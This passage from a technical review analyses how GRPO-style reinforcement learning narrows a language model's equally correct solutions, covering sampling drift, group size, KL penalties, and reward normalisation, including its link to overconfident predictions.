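The choice among common training methods changes the pace of training but not the average path. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove this for Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by that mean. With groups of 16, MaxRL's average step is about 15 times as long as Dr. GRPO's at P = 0.01 and about 1.2 times as long at P = 0.9, but both point in the same direction, as does GRPO's. The direction is the same for any rule that gives all correct responses in a group one advantage and all wrong ones another, with the advantages summing to zero, because the correct responses, however many there are, divide among the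 modes in proportion to q on average. In this model, the shares at a given success rate therefore do not depend on which of these methods training uses.

### A quantity that stays constant

The average path is awkward to follow through the probabilities, since each one depends on all the others. Barzdukas and colleagues found that exp(−z) behaves much more simply. Write Z for the sum of exp(z) over all responses, so that π_i = exp(z_i)/Z. The logit z_i moves at the rate π_i a_i, and so

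d/dt exp(−z_i) = −exp(−z_i) × π_i a_i = −a_i / Z

The exponentials cancel, and only the advantage on the right-hand side depends on i. Two correct responses have the same advantage, so exp(−z_a) and exp(−z_b) fall at the same rate and their difference stays constant.

If a is ahead, exp(−z_b) exceeds exp(−z_a) by some positive constant c. The ratio of their probabilities is then

π_a/π_b = exp(−z_b)/exp(−z_a) = 1 + c/exp(−z_a)

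Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among responses tied for the highest reward, any initial lead grows. Their proof shows that exp(−z_a) keeps falling and the ratio keeps rising as long as the policy gives some probability to wrong responses.

The sum of all the logits is also constant, because the rates π_i a_i add up to zero. The two constants together fix every probability at a given success rate. Suppose three correct responses start at 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and a single wrong response has the remaining 0.70. Their probabilities then develop as follows, with t again standing for the number of steps times the step size:

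| P | t | Leader | Second | Third | Leader's share q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 21 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.9995 | 1,270 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

While P rises to 0.95, the second response nearly triples its probability and the third more than doubles, even though their probabilities shrink relative to the leader's. After that they lose probability to the leader, but very slowly. The move from P = 0.99 to 0.9995 takes 15 times as long as the entire rise to 0.99. The log ratio of the leader's probability to the second response's grows at a rate of 0.014 at the start, 0.023 at its fastest, when P is about 0.66, and only 0.0003 at P = 0.9995.

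### Whether the winner takes everything

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether several tied responses can survive in the limit. d'Aliberti and colleagues state without proof that the leader's share goes to 1, which follows from the constant sum of the logits. The wrong responses' logits fall without bound, so at least one correct response's logit must rise without bound. The leader always has the highest logit among the correct responses, so its logit must rise without bound too. Then exp(−z) goes to zero for the leader but stays above a positive constant for every other correct response, so the ratio of the leader's probability to each of theirs grows without limit.

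In this model, collapse is therefore inevitable if one correct response starts strictly ahead and at least one response is wrong. If every response is correct, all advantages are zero and the shares don't change, however uneven they are. The feedback between equally good responses is driven by wrong responses, which training removes.

Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that once one outcome has the largest value of π × a, its log ratio to the others grows linearly, so the ratio grows exponentially. Linear growth requires a constant rate, but their theorem shows only that the rate is positive. For correct responses, the rate contains the factor 1 − P, which eventually shrinks like 1/t under exact gradients. The log ratio then grows like the logarithm of t, and the ratio grows like a power of t. In the example above, the ratio of the leader to the second response eventually grows like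 the square root of t, so doubling it takes four times as much training.

They also write that the initial values of π × a determine which outcome wins. This is wrong when the rewards are unequal. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the second-best response started with a larger π × a than the best one, but the best one still won.

### One wrong response or a thousand

The slow concentration in the table depends on an innocent-looking simplification, which is that all the wrong answers share one logit. Suppose instead that a thousand equally likely wrong responses share the 0.70, each with its own logit. The same two constants now give a very different result:

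| P | Leader's share, one wrong response | Leader's share, a thousand wrong responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

When there is only one wrong response, much of the rise in P, the total probability of the correct responses, comes from lowering the wrong response's logit, which doesn't change the ratios between correct responses. When there are a thousand, each starts with a probability of only 0.0007, so lowering its logit adds little to P. P then has to rise through the correct responses' own logits, and most of that increase goes to the leading correct response. By the time P reaches 0.95, the second response's probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04, whereas with one wrong response it rose to 0.29.

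The leader's ratio still doesn't grow exponentially. With m equally likely wrong responses, it eventually grows like t^(m/(m + 1)), which is slower than linear. But strong concentration can now occur before errors have almost vanished.

A language model can produce an enormous number of wrong responses, which suggests the second case. But a network that learns to avoid one wrong answer usually becomes less likely to give similar ones, and if that effect is strong, the wrong answers behave more like a single response. The severity of the collapse at a realistic accuracy therefore depends on how updates spread through shared parameters, and a model with independent logits leaves this out.

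### The dispute over inevitability

In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. The law they describe there also differs from the one they prove. It says that the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to their difference in reward. This is the replicator law, under which the ratio stays fixed when the rewards are equal. In their theorem, the change also depends on the probabilities themselves, and only the theorem supports their claim about equal rewards.

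The difference between the two laws also bears on what causes the collapse. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that following the natural gradient of the same expected reward preserves the ratios between tied responses. In the three-response example, the shares would stay at 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 all the way to P = 1. The objective is identical in both cases, so the expected reward can't be the whole cause, as Sinha and colleagues maintain. The account given by Lochab and colleagues and by d'Aliberti and colleagues, in which sampling and updating settle the shares, fits better. (This doesn't make a change of objective useless as a remedy. Sinha and colleagues' own remedy, inverse probability scaling, works by cancelling the factor π.)

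Regularisation is a separate question because adding an entropy bonus or KL penalty means the objective is no longer expected return. Sinha and colleagues write that their law holds regardless of these terms as long as the objective remains expected return, but later in the paper they claim only that the terms soften the collapse.

An entropy bonus adds τ times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward, so it makes all correct responses equally likely instead of collapsing onto one. Lochab and colleagues prove that this even split is optimal when τ is small enough. Their theorem also assigns wrong responses a probability of exactly zero. This is slightly too strong, because each wrong response keeps exp(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one.

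That leftover matters when wrong responses are numerous. With three correct responses, a million wrong ones and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy is right only 6% of the time. At τ = 0.05 it is right more than 99.9% of the time. An entropy bonus for a language model therefore has to be weak, and a weak bonus acts late. When P is high and the correct responses are nearly equal, the leader's log ratio changes at a rate of about

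(1 − P − τ)(π_a − π_b)

so the leader keeps pulling away until the error rate drops below τ, and only then does the bonus start to close the gap. A KL penalty of strength β behaves in the same way if the reference model gives the correct responses equal probability. With β at 0.001, the pull toward balance begins to dominate only when about one response in a thousand is wrong. Most training runs stop well before that, so in practice a weak penalty may make little difference to the narrowing even though it completely changes the end point.

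Sinha and colleagues' demonstration on a grid fits this reading. Two squares earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to square A and only 7 to square B. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both squares early in training, but ended up going to A nearly 100% of the time. The bonus itself favored A, because entropy is highest when all 42 paths are equally likely, and A would then get 35/42, or 83%, of the visits. The further rise from 83% to nearly 100% shows that this bonus was too weak to keep the policy at equal path probabilities for as long as it was trained, but not that every bonus would fail.

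### What counts as one response

The grid also leaves open what has a logit. Lochab and colleagues give one logit to each cluster of solutions that share a reasoning strategy, and d'Aliberti and colleagues give one to each solution mode. A language model has neither kind of logit, and the choice of what to give a logit can reverse the prediction.

In the puzzle with 3, 6 and 9, method a is a sum that can be written in six orders. Suppose the model uses each order with probability 0.05, for a total of 0.30, and uses method b, which it always writes the same way, with probability 0.10. The other 0.60 goes to wrong answers. If each method has one logit, a's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and b's at 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, so a pulls ahead. If each written expression has its own logit, the logit for each version of a rises at only 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, while b's still rises at 0.06, so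 b gains on a even though a is three times as common.

The feedback therefore favours whichever unit gets reinforced as a whole. In a network, reinforcing one way of writing the sum probably makes the other five more likely too, but only experiments can show by how much. In the grid, paths to the same square also share moves, so a policy that learns moves reinforces those paths together. If each path instead had its own logit and all the paths began equally likely, A's larger number of paths would give it no advantage.

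A variant of the Alice and Bob experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes close to testing the feedback between equally good responses in a real network. It used three characters that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. These characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the mixture. Reinforcement learning then used questions dated 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 characters answered equally well. Afterwards the model did well on 2025 questions but still badly on 2026 ones, as if the more common of the two suitable characters had come to dominate.

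If each character had one logit and always answered correctly within its years, the ratio between those two would have grown from 3:1 to about 39:1 by the time P reached 0.99. Under the replicator equation, it would have stayed at 3:1. The accuracies would be the same in both cases, because the researchers again took only the most likely token, and a character with a 3:1 lead would then answer every time. Further training on questions dated 2026 improved accuracy on that year, so the rarer character had probably not disappeared.

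### Leads that the mechanism cannot create

If two correct responses start with equal probabilities, the average training path keeps them equal. Feedback can only enlarge an existing lead, whether that lead comes from pretraining or from chance in sampling.

Small leads are also easily lost. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained with groups of 16 and made eight passes through their data, so each prompt got only eight groups. If two correct responses have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.10, a group of 16 contains on average 0.32 more copies of the first than of the second, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 1.9. Added up over groups, the average difference would match the standard deviation only after about 34 groups. With probabilities of 0.375 and 0.125, the average difference is 4 and the standard deviation about 2.6, so the more probable response usually appears more often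 even in a single group.

So the feedback alone is a good explanation for why a clear favourite among the correct responses becomes more dominant, but it can't explain how one of several nearly equal responses comes to dominate within a few passes. That requires either luck in the early groups or updates on other prompts that push in the same direction.

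## How small samples pick the leader and lose rare responses

Suppose the model uses methods a and b with probability 0.25 each and answers wrongly the other half of the time. A group of eight responses contains two of each method on average, but the two counts are equal in only about 20% of groups. When two methods are equally likely, the variance of the difference between their counts is G × P, where G is the group size and P is the methods' combined probability. Here the variance is 4, so the standard deviation is 2.

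Any difference between N_a and N_b changes the log ratio by ηA(N_a − N_b). Under GRPO, A depends on how many responses in the group are correct. In a group with W wrong responses and at least one correct one, the log ratio takes a random step with mean zero and standard deviation η√W. With a step size of 0.1 and four wrong responses, the standard deviation is 0.2, enough to make one method about 1.22 times as likely as the other.

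Chance determines which method gets this lead, and feedback then enlarges it. If training followed the average path from there and all wrong answers shared one logit, the ratio would grow from 1.22 to about 2.4 by the time P reached 0.99. With a thousand equally likely wrong answers, each with its own logit, it would grow to about 39. Chance matters most in the early groups, because later random steps shrink as wrong answers become rarer, and less training remains to enlarge them.

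Lochab and colleagues prove that unequal counts will eventually occur. Their proof assumes a policy that gives only correct responses, so every advantage is zero and unequal counts have no effect. The conclusion also holds when some responses are wrong and unequal counts can affect training.

### Three correct outputs out of twenty

The same researchers tested the idea in a simulation small enough to compute every probability exactly. The policy chooses one of 20 outputs, three of them correct, and each output has its own logit. Each of the 300 steps samples a group of outputs, rewards correct ones with 1 and the others with 0, and makes a GRPO update. The simulation records how often each output appears, the shares q of the three correct outputs, the entropy of those shares, the total probability of a correct output, and the ratios between the correct outputs' probabilities.

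They used three starting profiles and ran each five times with different random seeds:

| Starting ratio | Starting shares | Runs won by the first, second and third output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 5, 0, 0 |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 5, 0, 0 |

In all 15 runs, the correct outputs' shares collapsed toward a single output, while the total probability of a correct output stayed high. With the 4:2:1 start, the final entropy of the shares was about 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to a winner's share of roughly 0.96. With the milder skew, the entropy was 32% of its maximum and the winner's share was about 0.9. Runs that started from equal shares took longer to collapse.

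Five runs are too few to estimate each output's chance of winning, but a 3–1–1 split is unsurprising if the chances were equal. Lochab and colleagues attribute the win to over-representation in the first batch. That is probably too simple, since the second group's random step is about as large as the first's and can reverse a small lead. The simulation gives every output an independent logit, so it confirms what the equations predict for such a policy but does not show how a neural network behaves.

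### The comparison with genetic drift

The Wright–Fisher model is a standard model in population genetics of how chance alone can make one variant take over. As *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) describes it, each generation replaces the whole population by sampling at random, with replacement, from the one before. No variant has an advantage, but in a finite population one eventually takes over and the others die out. Biologists call the random changes in how common each variant is genetic drift, and they call the takeover fixation.

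Rad and colleagues draw the parallel with GRPO by treating the average update as natural selection and the error from sampling only a group of G responses as drift. This error is proportional to 1/√G, so quadrupling the group size halves it. It would remain even if the verifier made no mistakes.

The parallel holds for the first few updates from an equal start, when there are almost no differences in share for feedback to amplify. After that, the two processes differ. In the Wright–Fisher model, a variant's expected share never changes, and its chance of eventual fixation equals its current share. An output that starts with a share of 0.41 would therefore win five runs out of five only about 1% of the time. In the simulation with the milder skew, the leading output won all five, so drift alone is a poor explanation.

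*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the Wright–Fisher model to text that models generate from earlier generated text. If a new corpus completely replaces the old one and happens to omit a rare form, that form is permanently lost. A form with a frequency of 0.01 would have an 85% chance of being absent from a new corpus of 16 items.

A softmax policy still has a logit for a response it fails to sample, so the response isn't lost. Rad and colleagues' equation obscures this because it adds Wright–Fisher-type noise directly to the probabilities. In ordinary gradient training, the noise enters through the logits, and a change of δ in a rare response's logit changes its probability π by only about πδ. Unlucky sampling can therefore shrink that probability but can't reduce it to zero in one step.

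### When a group misses a response

A response with probability 0.01 appears in 15% of groups of 16 samples and 47% of groups of 64. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled eight groups of 16 per prompt in their training runs, so a response whose probability stayed at 0.01 would have had a 28% chance of never appearing.

With independent logits, the logit of a response missing from the group doesn't change, because the group's advantages sum to zero. The response's probability changes only because the softmax rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. This probability doesn't always fall, though Lochab and colleagues conclude that it must.

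Suppose two correct responses, a and b, have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.7. A group contains one copy of a and seven wrong answers, and the step size is 0.1. If the wrong answers share one logit, the update lowers their total probability enough to raise b from 0.10 to 0.11, even though b isn't in the group. If a thousand wrong answers each have their own logit, lowering seven of them frees almost no probability, and b falls to 0.094. In both cases b's share of the correct probability drops from 0.33 to 0.28. A correct response missing from the group always loses share when the group reinforces another correct response, even if its own probability rises.

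The feedback already includes these losses, because the average change in the log ratio, with its factor π_a − π_b, covers both the groups that miss b and the rare ones that contain it. Finite sampling makes b's path irregular, so it keeps losing a little share and occasionally regains some in a jump.

D'Aliberti and colleagues also bound how strongly training can act on a rare mode. If no advantage exceeds B in absolute value, the expected absolute size of the gradient for the mode's logit, averaged over the group, is at most

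2B π(1 − π)

A sampled response belongs to the mode with probability π. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to the mode's logit is 1 − π if it does and −π otherwise, so the expected absolute value of the gradient is π(1 − π) + (1 − π)π = 2π(1 − π). Multiplying this by the largest possible advantage gives the bound.

Under Dr. GRPO, B is less than 1, so the bound is about 0.02 for π = 0.01 and 0.0002 for π = 0.0001. Under GRPO, a single correct response in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1), or 3.9 for a group of 16, so the bound is correspondingly looser. The bound limits decreases in a logit as well as increases. A rare mode's logit hardly moves, and the mode loses probability because the logits of common correct modes keep rising.

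### Why medium-sized groups miss the most

A group that misses a rare correct response does harm only if it produces an update. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. Let τ be the total probability of the rare correct responses. A group contains none of them with probability (1 − τ)^G. Subtracting the groups that are all correct or all wrong leaves the probability of an active update that misses every rare correct response:

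(1 − τ)^G − (P − τ)^G − (1 − P)^G

For P = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Group size G | Group produces an update | Group produces an update and misses | Share of updates that miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The third column peaks at a group size of seven. Plyusov and colleagues infer that small groups preserve diversity because they seldom produce an update, that large groups preserve it because they include rare responses, and that the medium sizes most people use preserve it least.

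The last column shows that the rise on the left comes entirely from inactivity. Each update from a group of two is more likely to miss the rare responses than an update from a group of eight. In the independent-logit model with Dr. GRPO, group size changes the length of the average update but not its direction. A run with tiny groups therefore keeps its diversity mainly because it has learned less, and comparing runs at the same number of steps overstates how well tiny groups preserve diversity.

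Plyusov and colleagues use a simplified update from earlier work to study the responses a group misses. It gives every response outside the group a reward of zero and then subtracts a baseline. When the baseline is positive, the logits of all missed responses fall, including the correct ones. They prove that the total probability of missed correct responses can shrink even while P rises. GRPO's own baseline doesn't directly lower the logits of missed responses when logits are independent, but rescaling alone can produce the same outcome, as in the example with a thousand wrong answers.

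They also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, for 1,000 steps. P rose at every group size. They then calculated how much of the initial correct probability belonged to actions that ended at or above their starting probability. This fraction was high for very small and very large groups but fell sharply for a range of sizes in between. The researchers caution that the boundaries of this range depend on the starting distribution and don't predict where the range lies for a language model.

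For their test on a real model, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with three group sizes. The last column gives the average increase in negative log-likelihood for responses that were correct but improbable under the original model, so a larger number means these responses became less likely.

| Group size | Maths pass@1 (%) | Maths pass@256 (%) | Increase for rare correct responses |
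| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Pass@256 on tasks outside mathematics followed the same pattern (67.3, 55.9 and 61.7). The result for groups of two may reflect less learning, since that run also had the lowest pass@1 in mathematics. The comparison between groups of 8 and 32 is more informative, because the run with 32 improved accuracy more and still lost fewer rare responses. This fits the idea that better coverage helps, although the run with 32 also used four times as many samples.

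A modest increase in group size shouldn't help much. Going from 16 to 24 only lowers the chance of missing a response that has probability 0.01 from 0.85 to 0.79, and d'Aliberti and colleagues found almost no gain in diversity from that change.

### Committing to a worse response

Sampling can also make a policy settle on a lower-reward response that it would eventually abandon if trained with exact gradients. Chung, Thomas and colleagues showed this for the natural gradient in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). Estimating the natural gradient from a single sample requires dividing the sampled response's advantage by that response's probability. Across many samples, this cancels the factor π that favours common responses, but it makes individual updates very large when a rare response is sampled.

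The simplest example from Chung and colleagues has two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1. Both options score above the baseline, so the update reinforces whichever one the policy draws. A policy that draws the worse option a few times becomes more likely to draw it again. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share of runs that settled on the worse option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. The researchers also proved that the probability of drawing the worse option forever is greater than zero.

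Such a low baseline is called committal. A higher baseline makes the policy reduce the probability of mediocre options after trying them. Noise alone doesn't explain the difference. An experiment with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 compared two baselines equally far above and below the variance-minimising one, so both gave equally noisy updates. Some runs with the lower baseline ended at the second-best option, while all the runs shown with the higher one reached the best.

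*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) defines a committal rate, which measures how quickly a policy commits to an option it keeps drawing. If the policy draws the same option a at every step t, the committal rate is the largest exponent α for which 1 − π(a), the probability of drawing anything else, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. If α is greater than 1, these probabilities add up to a finite total over all future steps, so the policy may never try another option. The sampled natural gradient with a low fixed baseline makes 1 − π(a) shrink exponentially. Under ordinary gradient ascent with a constant positive advantage, it shrinks like 1/t, which is slow enough that the total is infinite. This agrees with Chung and colleagues' finding that, in the two-option problem, the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the better option but can stay near the worse one for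 a very long time.

The 2023 paper proves that the sampled natural gradient converges to an optimal policy when the baseline is the policy's mean reward. GRPO uses a similar baseline, the group's mean reward. A group with identical rewards produces no update, so sampling a response repeatedly can't concentrate the policy on it unless worse responses appear in the same groups.

These guarantees give no protection to equally good responses: an algorithm can satisfy the theorem and lose method b completely.

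Chung and colleagues propose drawing samples from a separate distribution that keeps a minimum probability on every option, and correcting the updates for the mismatch. They prove that this works if the minimum doesn't shrink too quickly. Such a minimum is easy to set with two or three options, but a language model has far too many possible responses for any minimum to be useful.

### Whether a lost response can return

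The collapse is not strictly irreversible, although Lochab and colleagues call it that once a response's probability is well below 1/G. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a response with probability 0.0001 will still appear in about one of every 625 groups of 16, and a positive advantage will then raise its logit.

For practical purposes, they are nearly right about a single prompt with independent logits. Eight groups are far fewer than 625. With a step size of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, each appearance raises a response's odds by only about 10%, so becoming a hundred times as likely would take 46 appearances even if its competitors gained nothing, and they usually do gain. A minority response survives mainly because updates become rare as P approaches 1. If it still has a tenth of the correct probability at that point, it may keep that share for a long time.

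A neural network has other ways to recover a mode that is missing from the current group. D'Aliberti and colleagues point out that shared parameters, regularisation and later samples can all affect it. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with three characters, the rarest one seems to have come back once further training rewarded it for something its rival couldn't do. When two methods solve the same problem equally well, the reward for correctness gives the rarer one no such advantage.

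## What dividing by the group's standard deviation does

GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO all subtract a mean from the rewards. The dispute is over whether to then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as only GRPO does.

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a group's whole update by one number, so it can't favour one response over another within that group, but it does change how much each group counts. The average update keeps its direction unless the standard deviation is related to which of two responses is gaining, in which case the direction can change and a different response can win.

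### Right and wrong answers

Suppose a fraction m of the group's responses is correct. The rewards then have mean m and standard deviation √(m(1 − m)), so a correct response gets the advantage √((1 − m)/m) and a wrong one gets −√(m/(1 − m)).

The average updates of GRPO and Dr. GRPO on one prompt point in the same direction, because the correct responses in a group divide among the modes in proportion to q on average, whatever m is. Only the lengths differ. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that Dr. GRPO's average update is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of P. For GRPO, averaging over m gives

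average GRPO update = E[√(m(1 − m))] / [P(1 − P)] × ∇P

where E is the average over groups and ∇P is the gradient of the success rate. The division therefore changes only the speed of training on a prompt. This doesn't require independent logits. It also holds for the weights of a network, provided that each sample is used for one update and the method doesn't divide by response length.

In a very large group m is almost exactly P, and the multiplier becomes 1/√(P(1 − P)), the form that Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, use in their analysis. For groups of ordinary size it is smaller:

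| P | Dr. GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 64 | GRPO, very large groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.875 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

As P approaches 1, the multiplier for groups of size G levels off at √(G − 1), because almost every group that produces an update then has exactly one wrong response. For groups of eight, GRPO is never more than about three times as fast as Dr. GRPO.

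The extra speed is greatest on prompts that the model has nearly solved. In a group with seven correct responses out of eight, the division raises the advantage of each correct response from 0.125 to 0.38 and lowers the wrong response's from −0.875 to −2.65. If six of the seven correct responses use method a and one uses method b, the log ratio of a to b grows three times as fast as it would under Dr. GRPO, compared with twice as fast when only four of the eight responses are correct.

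This matters because minority solutions survive mainly when updates fade early. In the earlier example with three correct responses and one wrong response, the leader's share took about 1,190 units of time to rise from 0.60 to 0.81. With division by the standard deviation and very large groups, it takes about 44 units. A run of fixed length therefore gets further along the same path, and the model ends up more accurate and its solutions less varied.

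### Where training settles under a KL penalty

When the objective includes a KL penalty, the division changes the balance between the reward and the reference model.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies an idealised GRPO with right/wrong rewards. In each round, a perfect optimiser maximises the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, using advantages computed from the previous round's policy. The optimal policy is the π* given earlier, with the advantage A in place of the reward. For large groups, the advantages of right and wrong responses differ by 1/√(P(1 − P)), so the odds of a correct response become

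P_new / (1 − P_new) = P_ref / (1 − P_ref) × exp(1 / [β√(P(1 − P))])

where P is the success rate of the previous round and P_ref is that of the reference model. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root so that the expression stays finite at P = 0 and P = 1.) The exponential is always greater than 1, so any success rate at which the process settles must be higher than P_ref. Mroueh calls this success amplification. He proves convergence only for starting points close enough to a fixed point, and only under a condition on β.

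With P_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, a far stronger penalty than people use in practice, the success rate settles at about 0.68. Without the division, the exponential would be exp(1/β) and the success rate would settle at 0.40. The equation for normalised GRPO also has a fixed point very close to 1, but a success rate that starts at 0.2 never reaches it.

Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for one pass through a set of grade-school maths problems. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success hardly changed on questions that the model never solved at the start, as the theory predicts. But the experiment provides little evidence about the fixed point, because at the β of 0.1 he used, the formula puts it above 0.999 for any question that the reference model solves even once in 100,000 attempts.

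Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, instead ask which policies GRPO would leave unchanged. They work with the penalty as GRPO's designers wrote it. When the samples come from the current policy, its gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL, although the designers meant to estimate KL(π‖π_ref). (Vojnovic and Yun use the name "reverse" for what is here the forward direction.) For large groups, an unchanging policy satisfies

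π(y) = βσ π_ref(y) / [βσ + r̄ − r(y)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. This is GX-Chen and colleagues' optimum for a forward penalty with βσ in place of β. The division therefore makes the penalty weaker as the policy becomes more consistent and σ shrinks. With β = 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite for a popular training library, and a reference model that is right 20% of the time, the policy settles at an error rate of about 0.1%. Without the division it would be 3.2%.

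In both analyses, the correct responses still end up in the reference model's proportions, but the division makes those proportions harder to reach. Without the division, a weak penalty starts to pull correct responses back toward them once the error rate falls below about β. The division strengthens the feedback but not the penalty, so for very large groups the threshold drops to about β². With β = 0.001, the threshold is then one error in a million responses instead of one in a thousand. For groups of eight, where the division's multiplier on the feedback levels off at 2.6, the threshold is about one in 2,600.

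### Small differences at full strength

When rewards are graded, the division removes their scale. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.9025 and a standard deviation of 0.0043, so the second response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0 give the same advantages. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would give the second response an advantage of 0.0075 in the first group and 0.75 in the second.

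If one response beats G − 1 tied ones by a gap g, it lies g(G − 1)/G above the mean, and the standard deviation is g√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the first by the second cancels the gap and gives the winner an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64. Programs usually add a small constant, typically 0.000001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes no difference here.

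The effect is clearest in groups of two. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the response with the higher reward then gets +1 and the other gets −1, so only the order of the rewards matters.

This can help a response that is actually better. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the ordinary gradient raised the second-best response's logit more than four times as fast as the best one's. With groups of two and the division, the average rates are 0.12 for the second-best and 0.09 for the best, so the best response falls behind much more slowly. Once the wrong response has disappeared, the best response gains on the second-best 20 times as fast as under Dr. GRPO with the same group size.

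Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a problem when the differences in reward have nothing to do with quality. Suppose methods a and b are equally good and equally likely, every response is correct, and the scorer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a group of eight and a step size of 0.1, GRPO changes the log ratio of a to b by about 0.28 per group in a random direction, however small the noise is. Dr. GRPO changes it by about 0.0026. After about 13 groups, GRPO will typically have made one method nearly three times as likely as the other, which would take Dr. GRPO more than 100,000 groups. With right/wrong rewards, neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO would change the ratio, because every response would get the same reward.

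A small but consistent preference has a stronger effect than noise. Consider a bonus of 0.01 for short answers. In a group with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the bonus is worth about 0.02 after the division. In a group where everything is correct, the bonus is the only difference, and it gets the full weight that correctness would otherwise have. If method b takes more words than method a, training will then remove b as if it were a mistake. (A small bonus for unusual answers gets the same magnification.)

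### Overconfident predictions

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found a task where dividing by the standard deviation changes which answer wins. The model has to state the probability of an event. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and the average reward is highest when the stated probability matches the true one.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.8. When the event happens, 0.8 scores higher by 0.13. When it doesn't, 0.8 scores lower by 0.41. On average, 0.8 scores lower by 0.03, so without the division, training favours the honest prediction, 0.7. After the division, 0.8 gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Its average advantage is then +0.4, so training favours 0.8 instead. By the same reasoning, training favours 0.9 over 0.8 and 0.99 over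 0.9.

The effect is weaker in larger groups but has the same cause. Once most predictions are above 0.5, rewards vary more in groups where the event did not happen, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it. The imbalance grows as predictions become more extreme.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on synthetic questions with known probabilities, using a simple policy with a separate logit for each prediction from 0.01 to 0.99. GRPO drove every prediction to one of the two extremes. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using real laboratory results. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies:

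| Method | Synthetic questions | Gene experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The model trained with GRPO was about as accurate as the others at saying whether an effect was more likely than not (67% against 67–68%), so someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. On the gene task, the researchers evaluated all the models at the same late point in training, although the GRPO model's score on validation data had begun to fall much earlier. Stopping its training early might have narrowed the gap. The synthetic result doesn't have this weakness, and removing only the division by the standard deviation fixed the problem on both tasks.

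### A bonus that training cannot turn down

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied language-model agents that carry out multi-step tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, success earned 10 points and failure earned none. Wang added a reward at each step for improvement in the agent's predictions of what it would observe next. This extra reward could total at most 0.1 points per attempt.

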